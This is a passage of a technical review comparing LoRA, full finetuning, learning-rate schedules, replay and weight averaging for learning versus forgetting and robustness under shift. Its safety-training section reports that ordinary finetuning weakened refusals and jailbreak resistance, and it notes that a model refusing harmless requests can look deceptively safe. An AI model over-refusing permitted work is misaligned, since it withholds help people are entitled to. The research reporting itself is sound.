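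Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent with 13 trainable parameters, and to 95 per cent with 120. They swept the learning rate at each size and averaged over three seeds. Training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes, so the same counting argument allows up to 90,000 bits. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is about 0.2 per cent of that limit.

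Supervised finetuning improved accuracy far less with such small updates, reaching 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a worked solution has to learn its wording as well as its reasoning, because the data doesn't mark which parts matter. A reward depends only on the result, so the irrelevant details cancel out over many answers.

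None of this is evidence that large updates generalise worse. Like the findings on intrinsic dimension, it shows only that a small set of updates can be enough. In a second experiment, on harder problems, full finetuning had the highest average over six tests for all three models:

| Model | Before training | Smallest update tested | About 100,000 parameters | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
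| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16 parameters) | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13 parameters) | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | 43.7 (196 parameters) | 55.0 | 59.5 |

Morris and colleagues took the full-finetuning scores from another paper, so differences in training could explain the small gaps in the first two rows. But accuracy shows no sign of falling once the update becomes large.

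The number of parameters needed also depends on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, and they barely improved with fewer than five. This is possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge and that finetuning mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. A task that requires new knowledge might need a much larger update, but they tested only mathematics.

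## Experiments on how much earlier ability is lost

To measure forgetting, researchers score each finetuned model on the new task and on abilities it had before. A 2024 study found that LoRA preserves earlier abilities better than full finetuning. Later work traced much of the difference to the learning rate.

### LoRA learns less and forgets less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics, using two methods for each subject. One was continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, such as Python files or web pages about mathematics. The other was instruction finetuning on roughly 70 to 100 million tokens of questions with answers, with up to 16 passes over the data.

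The study measured learning with HumanEval, 164 programming problems in which the model's code must pass tests, and with the word problems of GSM8K. It measured forgetting by averaging the scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. It applied LoRA to all the weight matrices in every layer, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The table gives each method's best new-task score, with LoRA at rank 256. The forgetting scores don't always come from the same checkpoint as the best new-task score.

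| Training data | New task, full finetuning | New task, LoRA | General score, full finetuning | General score, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 | 22.4 | 54.5 | 61.7 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 | 20.3 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| Code, instructions | 49.7 | 49.8 | 41.4 | 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, instructions | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

After training on code, LoRA kept far more general ability than full finetuning, but after training on mathematics its advantage was less than one point. With code instructions, rank-256 LoRA learned as much as full finetuning and forgot less. Lower ranks forgot even less but also learned less. With raw mathematical text, full finetuning learned much more than LoRA without forgetting more. Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seems to offer the better balance for code, while full finetuning seems better for mathematics. Because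 each dataset showed a different pattern, they found it hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally.

Part of the gap on raw code may come from the learning rate. Biderman and colleagues list a rate of 0.00001 for both LoRA and full finetuning in that experiment, but in their instruction finetuning, LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full finetuning. Too low a rate would make LoRA learn less and forget less, whatever its rank.

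They also tested whether ordinary regularisation could protect earlier abilities as well as LoRA did, by adding either weight decay or attention dropout (randomly ignoring some of the links between words) to full finetuning on code instructions. Neither noticeably reduced forgetting, whereas rank-256 LoRA learned as much and forgot less. But weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, not towards the pretrained weights W0, so it isn't the penalty that regression theory suggests as a substitute for a restricted update. The experiment is evidence against these two regularisers, at two strengths each, but not against soft regularisation in general.

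LoRA also kept the model's answers more varied than full finetuning did. The researchers had each model attempt every HumanEval problem 50 times and counted the distinct programs. The pretrained model produced the most, full finetuning the fewest, and LoRA fell in between. This measure is coarse because two programs that differ only in formatting count as distinct. The extra variety didn't help LoRA solve more problems over many attempts. When the models sampled more randomly, full finetuning did better than rank-256 LoRA if both had fewer than 64 attempts per problem, and the two were equal beyond that.

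Low-rank LoRA may have learned less because the full-finetuning updates had a high rank. For continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues counted how many singular directions account for 90 per cent of the variance in each update. Even at the earliest checkpoint, the number was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it rose with more data.

A high-rank update doesn't show that the task needs that many directions, because noise alone can raise the rank, as it did in the regression example. Biderman and colleagues found that adding small random numbers to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern of singular values. They acknowledge that low-rank solutions may exist that full finetuning doesn't typically find. They didn't measure the rank for instruction finetuning, where high-rank LoRA nearly matched full finetuning.

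On a broader set of instructions called Tülu-v2-mix, the method that forgot less depended on how long training lasted. After two epochs, full finetuning did better than LoRA on the new abilities and had forgotten less. By the fourth epoch, full finetuning had started to get worse, and after six it had forgotten the most. LoRA did best after about four epochs.

### Comparing every learning rate

Biderman and colleagues swept the learning rate for each method, but their curves of learning against forgetting use only one rate per method, chosen for performance on the new task. In their two-epoch sweeps, full finetuning reached at least 90 per cent of its best score at two other rates for code and three for mathematics, while LoRA did so at no other rate. If any of those other rates caused less forgetting, the curves would not show it.

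In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu and colleagues drew a frontier for each method using every learning rate and saved checkpoint. The frontier contains the models that no other model from the same method beat on both learning and forgetting. They did this for Llama-2-7B and for a version of GPT-2 with about 123 million parameters. They pretrained GPT-2 themselves on 8 billion tokens of web text, so they could measure forgetting directly as the rise in loss on that kind of text.

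In both cases, the frontier for full finetuning lay beyond the one for LoRA, so every LoRA checkpoint had a better fully finetuned counterpart. This was true even though Liu and colleagues tried fewer settings for full finetuning. On Llama-2-7B, they tried four learning rates for full finetuning and four for each of three LoRA ranks. On GPT-2, they tried four for full finetuning and five for each of four ranks.

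They also reproduced the earlier result from their own Llama runs by picking the learning rate with the best mathematics score for each method. At those rates, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full finetuning. When they picked lower rates, full finetuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Both results can hold because full finetuning forgets more than LoRA at the setting that is best for the new task, but has other settings that forget less than LoRA at the same level of learning.

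The learning rate could matter more than the rank. In the reproduction, rank-64 LoRA forgot more than rank-256 LoRA. Training at rank 256 had diverged at the highest learning rate, so its best run used a lower one. On GPT-2, higher ranks generally gave better trade-off frontiers, the opposite of what one would expect if a tight limit on rank protected old abilities.

The two studies overlap only on mathematics, so their results conflict less than they appear to. All the LoRA settings that Liu and colleagues list are for MetaMathQA, the same mathematics instructions on which Biderman and colleagues found full finetuning slightly preferable. Biderman and colleagues found a clear advantage for LoRA on code, which Liu and colleagues did not include in their Llama-2-7B experiment. That experiment also lasted a single epoch, while Biderman and colleagues found the heaviest forgetting in long runs.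 A full sweep on code over many epochs would be a harder test for full finetuning.

How much a model forgets also depends on the optimiser. Liu and colleagues pretrained one copy of GPT-2 with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and another with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a unit. On mathematics, code and general instructions, each copy had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting when they finetuned it with the optimiser used in its pretraining. Models finetuned with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser, learned the tasks reasonably well but forgot much more at the same level of learning.

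To explain this, they approximate the forgetting caused by an update to one layer as

forgetting ≈ ½ × average of ‖ΔW x‖²,

where x is the layer's input when the model reads pretraining text. An update does little harm if it acts mainly on inputs that such text rarely produces. Liu and colleagues found that AdamW leaves these inputs sparser than Muon does, meaning that more of their entries are close to zero. They argue that updates from the same optimiser fit this structure better, though their proof relies on strong assumptions about it. The formula also shows why a low rank gives no guarantee against forgetting. A rank-one update can still change the output greatly if it acts on a direction that most inputs share.

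A mismatched optimiser probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Biderman and colleagues. They used Lion, which Liu and colleagues place in the same family as AdamW, the optimiser used to train Llama 2.

Neither study tested OFT or BOFT. The PEFT-Arena benchmark used a single learning rate for PEFT methods, so it doesn't show whether OFT would keep its advantage over full finetuning in a full sweep like this one.

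### What gentler settings cost

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) measured how much lowering the learning rate to limit forgetting also reduces learning. Its main question was whether supervised finetuning causes more forgetting than on-policy training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. It tested no adapters and left low-rank finetuning to future work, so its supervised runs presumably train every weight. The results therefore don't show how LoRA compares with full finetuning, but they show how much forgetting depends on the settings.

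For one task, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to choose which software tools to call and with what inputs. They trained it for two epochs at each of two settings, a harsher one with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64, and a gentler one with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16. The gentler setting scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more on six tests of earlier ability. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points equals one question.

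Llama-3.1-8B improved more on a new task and kept more of its earlier ability when it was finetuned with a learning rate five times lower and a batch size eight times smaller. The new task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The harsher setting raised the MMLU score by 9.34 points but lowered the average score on five other tests by 33 points. The gentler setting raised the MMLU score by 12.13 points and the average on the other tests by 0.55.

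Most of the loss was on tests where the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. In the tool-use experiment, the harsher setting lowered Qwen's score for following precise instructions from 73.3 to 40.1, but lowered its MMLU score only from 71.8 to 70.5. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting only with multiple-choice tests, so they may have missed much of the damage from both methods.

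Some tasks do involve a trade-off. When Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen on questions from the American bar exam, the setting with the best combined score gained 23.3 points on the exam and lost 9.9 points of earlier ability. Among settings that lost no more than two points, the largest gain was 7.3. Self-distillation did better, gaining 26.7 points and losing 5.4. In this on-policy method, the model writes its own answers and learns to match the predictions of a copy that has seen a correct solution. Tuning the learning rate therefore doesn't always remove forgetting, and a different training signal can sometimes help more.

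### Why the learning rate matters

Low learning rates might forget less only because they learn less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, ruled this out by comparing models at equal training loss. They finetuned four language models, each with about a billion parameters, on a dataset of conversations. At any given training loss, the runs with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their internal representations of text had also rotated further from those of the pretrained model. (Comparing LoRA with full finetuning at equal fit is a separate matter, which depends on measurements of the weights.)

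Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single training steps. When they lengthened a step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion, but each further increase lowered the loss by less. A large step therefore causes more rotation per unit of improvement, and the difference adds up over many steps.

This can't be the whole explanation. If the weights could move in only one direction, two runs that approached the minimum from the same side and reached the same loss would have the same weights, whatever their step size. High learning rates must also cause movement that doesn't lower the loss. Random differences between batches may cause some of it. With an optimiser like Adam, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate η. Over t steps, steps in the same direction add up to about tη, while steps in random directions add up to about √t × η. Taking ten times as many steps at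 a tenth of the learning rate leaves the first total unchanged but makes the second about three times smaller.

Joshi and colleagues tracked the total size of the weight change during training, using several measures of distance, and saw no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot a great deal and those that didn't. This doesn't fit the account above well, because if random movement were the main cause of forgetting, the runs with heavy forgetting should generally have moved further. The direction of the change probably matters more than its size, as the formula from Liu and colleagues also implies. The finding is also a problem for the idea that a finetuned model keeps its abilities simply by staying close to W0.

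A learning rate that causes little forgetting in one model can also cause much more in another. Rofin and colleagues finetuned checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and found that later ones forgot more at high learning rates. They link this to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model where the loss curves more steeply. In SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, forgetting rose abruptly at the point in pretraining where its developers had begun to lower the rate. The evidence is mostly correlational, and the experiments include neither LoRA nor test scores on the finetuning task. But the results suggest that using a learning rate from work on another model can make full finetuning look worse than it is.

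### When a lower rate is not enough

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, found that a uniformly low learning rate reduced learning too much. Their proposed schedule, FINCH, uses a low rate while the loss is high and raises it as the loss falls. It trains every weight and leaves the training objective unchanged.

The idea comes from a bound on how much one step can raise the loss on old tasks. For a learning rate η and a current batch loss L, the increase is at most

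C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the network. The proof first limits the change in the model's predictions by the size of the gradient, and then shows that the gradient is at most a constant times √L. FINCH therefore sets η in proportion to 1/√L, which keeps the bound about the same at every step.

In the main test, models learned facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on questions about the authors and the average change on four general tests:

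| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, general change | Llama-3-8B, new facts | Llama-3-8B, general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Full finetuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full finetuning, low rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Full finetuning, penalty on distance from W0 | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

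The low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also more than half of the learning on Qwen3-4B. FINCH learned about as much as ordinary full finetuning and forgot very little. Across two models and three tasks, losses in general ability totaled 61.9 points for ordinary full finetuning and 3.9 for FINCH.

The poor result for the low learning rate seems to contradict Joshi and colleagues, but the experiments differ in several ways, including the number of steps. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models to a fixed loss and found that, at low rates, halving the rate doubled the steps required. Joshi and colleagues partly made up for their lower rate with smaller batches, which gave four times as many steps in the same two epochs. The low-rate runs of Prashant and colleagues may have stopped too early if they had only as many steps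 as the others.

The papers also chose their settings differently. Prashant and colleagues swept the settings for each baseline and reported the checkpoint with the best new-task score, so their table shows ordinary full finetuning at its most aggressive, with the low learning rate at the other extreme. If the model learned nearly as much and forgot much less at some rate in between, that result would not appear in the table. Liu and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both looked for such rates.

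The tasks may also matter. Facts about invented people can't be in the model already, so learning them may require a larger change than learning to answer tool-use questions in the right form. The bar exam, where Joshi and colleagues found a real trade-off, probably also requires a lot of new knowledge.

None of these explanations supports restricting which updates finetuning can make. LoRA caused less forgetting than ordinary full finetuning on both models, by 2.2 and 3.7 points, but much more than FINCH, which can make any update.

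The bound does not fully explain the experimental results. It sums over training steps, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves its main term unchanged. Yet Rofin and colleagues found that models trained at lower learning rates forget less at the same training loss. Prashant and colleagues present the bound as motivation for the schedule and do not claim that it is tight.

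### Penalties and replay

The penalty in the table pulls the weights towards W0, as the regression theory suggests. It reduced forgetting by about as much as LoRA did, somewhat more on Qwen3-4B and somewhat less on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss of learning. Biderman and colleagues did not test this kind of penalty, because their weight decay pulled the weights towards zero.

A penalty on distance penalizes movement equally in all directions, although old abilities are more sensitive to some directions than to others. Near the pretrained weights, moving a distance w in a direction with curvature h raises the old loss by about ½hw². If one direction has curvature 1 and another 0.01, the weights can move ten times as far in the second for the same increase in old loss. A penalty weighted by curvature restricts movement mainly in the directions that raise the old loss most.

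LaLoRA applies such a penalty to LoRA, estimating the curvature only for the adapter's own weights to save computation. The rank limit restricts which updates are possible, and the penalty favors some of those updates over others. The need for the penalty is consistent with the formula from Liu and colleagues, because a rank limit alone doesn't keep an update away from sensitive directions.

Replay protects the model's outputs instead of its weights. While the model trains on the new task, it also trains on text like that from its earlier training. Marek and colleagues minimise

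loss on the new task + λ × loss on the replayed text,

where λ sets the strength of the protection. The replay loss can be the ordinary one for predicting the next token. It can also be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the finetuned model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of the original. Any update is allowed, including a large one of high rank, as long as the predictions on old text stay about the same.

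Developers often can't replay a model's original training data, because most companies don't publish it. Marek and colleagues instead replayed text generated by the model itself. They trained a model with two million parameters on four small tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. When it also trained on examples generated by a frozen copy of itself, it lost no accuracy on the earlier tasks.

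The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained to hold conversations. To get text for the KL penalty, Marek and colleagues gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced passages resembling scientific abstracts, stories and computer code. They then finetuned it to write Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. With the penalty, the model lost almost none of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. The penalty worked as well with the model's own text as with a public dataset that stood in for Llama's original training data.

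In this experiment, replaying the public dataset with ordinary next-token training caused more forgetting than no replay at all, perhaps because the model was learning to imitate another unfamiliar source. The KL penalty avoids this because it only trains the model to keep its own predictions. On text that the original model wrote, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but the KL gradient is less noisy because it uses the original model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, not just the token that was sampled.

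Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 205 million parameters on general web text, then finetuned it on mathematical text to compare replay with LoRA. LoRA learned less than full finetuning and also forgot more, while full finetuning with replay forgot the least. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which is probably too low for LoRA and may account for its weak learning. Even so, the result shows that a method that learns less doesn't always forget less.

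In tests on small models, replay also allowed high learning rates without much forgetting, so the models reached the target loss in far less time. Lowering the learning rate still reduced forgetting a little, but with diminishing returns.

Even replay can't prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with six million parameters on English and Spanish, using about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then finetuned it on Spanish. However they set the penalty, the model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones that started from the same pretraining loss. Forgetting here came from too little capacity, which a tighter limit on the update could not fix.

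### Safety training of reasoning models

Ordinary finetuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. After Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen on bar exam questions, its score for handling harmful prompts fell from 77.2 to 65.2, and its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 21.5 to 10.7. Conversely, training a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at reasoning.

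*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* reports that supervised finetuning on examples of refusals made reasoning models about as safe with LoRA as with full finetuning. Full finetuning lowered the models' scores in mathematics, science and coding, while LoRA kept them close to the original scores. LoRA with rank 1 was enough to make the models safe and preserve their reasoning ability.

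Rank 1 may suffice because refusing is a simple change for a model that can already recognise a harmful request. The model has to connect that recognition to a different kind of answer, which may require little more than one new direction in each layer. According to the regression theory, a limit on rank helps most in such cases. Learning to program from billions of tokens is a very different task, and Biderman and colleagues found that even rank 256 was insufficient for it.

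It is less certain that full finetuning has to damage reasoning. A setting chosen only for how reliably the model refuses could easily be as damaging as the worst ones in Joshi and colleagues' experiments. A fair test would sweep the learning rate for both methods and score every run on refusal and reasoning. It would also need to check for unnecessary refusals, since a model that refuses harmless requests can look very safe.

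## Tests on data that differ from the training data

Models often have to work on data unlike their finetuning examples, such as satellite images from another continent. Most of the evidence on how finetuning handles such shifts comes from image classifiers. In some tests, restricted updates do much better than full finetuning, but full finetuning can often match them with a better starting point or a shorter update.

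### How a new output layer can distort features

To adapt an image model to new classes, people usually replace its output layer with one that has random weights. The earlier layers turn an image into features, a list of numbers that the output layer combines into a prediction. Linear probing trains only the new output layer, while full finetuning changes the output layer and the features together. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that changing both at once can harm predictions on data that differ from the training data, even if the pretrained features are perfect.

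Their argument uses a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features Bx, and the output layer v turns these into the prediction vᵀBx. For a training example with target y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2(vᵀBx − y)vxᵀ.

Each step therefore changes B only along the training inputs. If a direction u is orthogonal to all of them, xᵀu is zero for every training input x, so the features Bu don't change. The same output layer acts on both the changed and the unchanged features, but training fits it only to the changed ones.

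Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained model's only feature is already x₁ + x₂. Then B = (1, 1), and the correct output weight is v = 1. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero. Linear probing finds v = 1, which is right for every input. Full finetuning from v = 0 raises both v and the first entry of B until their product is 1. If the steps are very small, v² − ‖B‖² keeps its initial value of −2, so training ends at v = 0.79 and B = (1.27, 1). The model then predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero.

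Early stopping doesn't help, because v rises from 0 to 0.79 and never reaches 1. A lower learning rate doesn't help either, because the calculation already assumes tiny steps. A rank limit wouldn't help, because the change in B already has rank one. The initial value of v does matter. If v starts at 2, it ends at 1.82, which makes the error on x₂ much larger. If v starts at 1, the model already fits the data, so training changes nothing.

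Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result under strong assumptions. They assumed that the true rule has the same two-layer form, without noise, and that the pretrained features are close to the right ones. They also assumed that the training inputs leave many directions uncovered, that the shifted data include those directions, and that training takes infinitely small steps from a random or zero output layer. As the pretrained features approach the right ones, linear probing's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with full finetuning's, no matter when full finetuning stops. On new examples from the training distribution, full finetuning does better because it can correct small flaws in the features.

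In the theorem, the lower bound on full finetuning's error depends on how far the initial output layer is from the ideal one. This suggests training the output layer on frozen features first and then finetuning the whole network from there, which Kumar and colleagues call LP-FT. Their proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect pretrained features, for which linear probing is already enough, so the evidence for using LP-FT comes from experiments.

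### Ten tests with shifted images

Kumar and colleagues finetuned image models on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. They swept the learning rate for full finetuning and chose it by accuracy on the training distribution. The table gives the averages and five of the ten shifted tests, in per cent:

| Test | Full finetuning | Output layer only | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the training distribution | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
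| Average on shifted data | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet: from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17: from some species of an animal group to others | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| FMoW: from satellite images of North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| STL: from CIFAR-10 to another set of everyday objects | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1: from CIFAR-10 to a close copy | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

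Linear probing beat full finetuning on eight of the ten shifted tests. The two exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely resemble the original data. DomainNet and two variants of ImageNet account for nearly 90% of the average gap. On DomainNet, full finetuning was also less accurate on the training distribution (84.5% versus 89.4%), so the shift doesn't fully explain its poor result there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small training set, about 20,000 images, may be the cause.

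Further tests support their explanation. Even when they chose the learning rate and stopping time using the shifted test images themselves, full finetuning averaged 61.3 per cent, against 67.1 for linear probing. Full finetuning did better than linear probing when the pretrained features were worse, as the theory predicts. With a weaker pretrained model on Living-17, it scored 71 per cent on the shifted images and linear probing scored 66.

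The evidence that features change unevenly is less clear. On Living-17, full finetuning moved the features of images from the training distribution by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of shifted images moved less, as predicted, but the difference is small, whereas in the linear model features don't move at all in directions the training data don't cover. Real shifted images evidently have much in common with the training images.

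The two-stage remedy ends with full finetuning, so it can reach every update that ordinary full finetuning can. It did better than both alternatives on average, so the poor results came from the starting point, not the range of possible updates. But the remedy moved the features only about a twentieth as far as ordinary full finetuning did, so it kept the model close to its pretrained state without a hard constraint. On Living-17, it worked better than explicit regularisation or a higher learning rate for the output layer.

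This mechanism mainly concerns models that need a new output layer. It could apply to classification tasks such as those in GLUE, but it doesn't directly apply to finetuning a language model to write text, where people usually keep the pretrained output layer.

### Averaging pretrained and finetuned weights

Finetuning can reduce accuracy on shifted data even when it starts from a good output layer. CLIP can classify images without finetuning by comparing them with captions such as "a photo of a lemon", and these captions also provide a good initial output layer. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) finetuned CLIP on ImageNet from this starting point, and its accuracy on shifted images still fell.

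Their remedy, WiSE-FT, takes a weighted average of the pretrained and finetuned weights after training:

(1 − α)W0 + α(W0 + ΔW) = W0 + αΔW.

It therefore keeps the direction and rank of the update and only makes it shorter. These are the results for a large CLIP model, with α = 0.5:

| Model | ImageNet | Average on five shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Output layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
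| Full finetuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| Full finetuning, then averaging | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Applying half of the full-finetuning update did better on both measures than applying all of it. It also beat training only the output layer, which restricts the update far more. On six further shifts, averaging the pretrained and finetuned weights raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original distribution by at most 0.3 points.

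Wortsman and colleagues explain this most fully for the output layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The pretrained model was more confident on shifted images and the finetuned one on ImageNet, so the average tended to follow the model that was more reliable on each kind of data. Averaging the weights of whole networks isn't guaranteed to average their outputs, and if the networks were trained from separate random starting points, the result usually does no better than chance. In their experiments, however, accuracy stayed high all along the straight line from the pretrained weights to the finetuned ones.

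The learning rate had a large effect on accuracy under shift, which would not show up in ordinary validation. With ten epochs of training, rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. Tuning settings for accuracy on the finetuning task can therefore lead to much worse accuracy under shift, just as it can lead to heavy forgetting.

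Averaging is closely related to a penalty on the distance from W0. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a benchmark for finetuning models of molecules, points out that such a penalty also mixes the old and new weights, but in different proportions in different directions. The penalty barely restricts the update in directions where the loss curves steeply, whereas averaging shortens the update by the same factor in every direction. In the CLIP experiments, no strength of the penalty matched the best averaged models. Averaging may work better partly because it also shortens the update in the steep directions.

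Averaging also changes the comparison with PEFT. In *Lessons and Insights from a Unifying Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) finetuned a smaller CLIP model on 100 images from each ImageNet class. Full finetuning and eight PEFT methods all scored between 74.7 and 76.6 per cent on ImageNet. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, full finetuning averaged 42.5 per cent and the PEFT methods averaged between 54.7 and 56.9. Because the methods did about equally well on ImageNet itself, this gap is strong evidence that restricted updates can be more robust. But when Mai and colleagues averaged each finetuned model with the pretrained one, full finetuning scored higher than the PEFT methods on both ImageNet and the shifted versions.

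For LoRA, the same averaging amounts to multiplying BA by α. Averaging also improved the PEFT methods, but less than it improved full finetuning. This fits the idea that full finetuning had changed the weights in a useful direction, but by too much. Luo and colleagues likewise saw good few-shot accuracy when full finetuning made very small changes to the weights. If Mai and colleagues chose the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy, that choice may also explain part of the original gap of at least 12 points.

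Recent retests confirm that averaging can help, but not in every case. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) finetuned a large model on 200 bird species and measured an accuracy of 71.6 on a separate set of birds. Averaging this model equally with the pretrained model raised that accuracy to 82.3, while accuracy on the target birds stayed about the same, moving from 91.1 to 91.5. On a harder measure, the score on the separate set rose only from 13.7 to 15.1.

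*Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that averaging improved all the baselines on DomainNet but made them worse on iWildCam, a set of camera-trap photographs of wildlife. The paper attributes this to CLIP's poor accuracy on such images before finetuning, since a weak pretrained model contributes less. Yet Wortsman and colleagues reported a gain of 6.2 points on iWildCam, where their pretrained model was also weak, so the outcome must also depend on other details.

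Neither the two-stage method nor weight averaging helped in a test on PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about images. In *LARGO* (2025), ordinary LoRA averaged 40.84 per cent on five sets of questions that differed from the training data, compared with 40.43 for the two-stage method and 40.18 for weight averaging. PaliGemma writes its answers as text and doesn't need a new output layer, so the two-stage method probably had little to fix.

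*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) averages a late finetuning checkpoint with an early one instead of with the pretrained model. The aim is to keep the early checkpoint's variety of answers and the late one's accuracy. The averaged model was more likely to solve AIME problems within a given number of attempts and was a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

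### Which features each method relies on

Two models can fit the same training data by using different features, and a shift in the data may make one set of features useless while the other still works. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that full finetuning strongly favoured simple features on every task, which is known as simplicity bias. LoRA consistently favoured features that were already common in the pretraining data, which the paper calls similarity bias. The paper proposes that these biases explain why the two methods arrive at different solutions.

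Neither preference is always better when the test data differ from the training data. For example, a hospital might train a model to detect pneumonia using scans in which most of the positive cases come from a machine that leaves a bright square in one corner. The square is a simple feature, and a model that relies on it will fail at hospitals with other machines. Similarity bias would help if such squares were rare in the pretraining images and the textures of diseased tissue were common. But if the machine printed its name instead, and the pretraining images contained a lot of printed text, similarity bias would favour the name. Similarity bias could also make LoRA slow to learn a reliable sign of disease that is rare in the pretraining data.

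*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) tested simplicity bias with synthetic "dominoes", pictures that join a simple image to a complex one. During training, the simple half almost always agrees with the label, so a model can do well without using the complex half. In one test, the simple half is random, so a model that relies on it does badly.

Full finetuning was especially likely to rely on the simple half. Linear probing did best on the randomised test when the simple half had matched the label at least 99 per cent of the time during training. When the correlation was weaker, changing the features moderately worked better than leaving them unchanged, provided that training started from a suitable output layer. Keeping the pretrained features intact is therefore most useful when the simple feature predicts the training labels almost as well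 as the reliable one.

The early-stopping calculation suggests that a simplicity bias can arise when a feature with large, consistent variation fits the labels before a subtler one has much effect.

### Other tests of robustness

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) finetuned an image model on one style of picture from DomainNet and tested it on the others. They found the opposite of Kumar and colleagues: full finetuning had the highest accuracy on the other styles, at 73 per cent, and linear probing the lowest, at 61. Five PEFT methods, including LoRA and BitFit, had similar accuracy to one another. The training style mattered nearly as much as the method, with average accuracy ranging from 64 per cent after training on photographs to 73 after training on infographics.

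The two studies used different pretrained models, and the theory predicts that full finetuning will do better when the pretrained features suit the task less well. Li and colleagues also reported the highest accuracy on shifted data reached at any point in training, which favours any method whose accuracy on those data rises and then falls. Kumar and colleagues chose their checkpoints without using shifted data.

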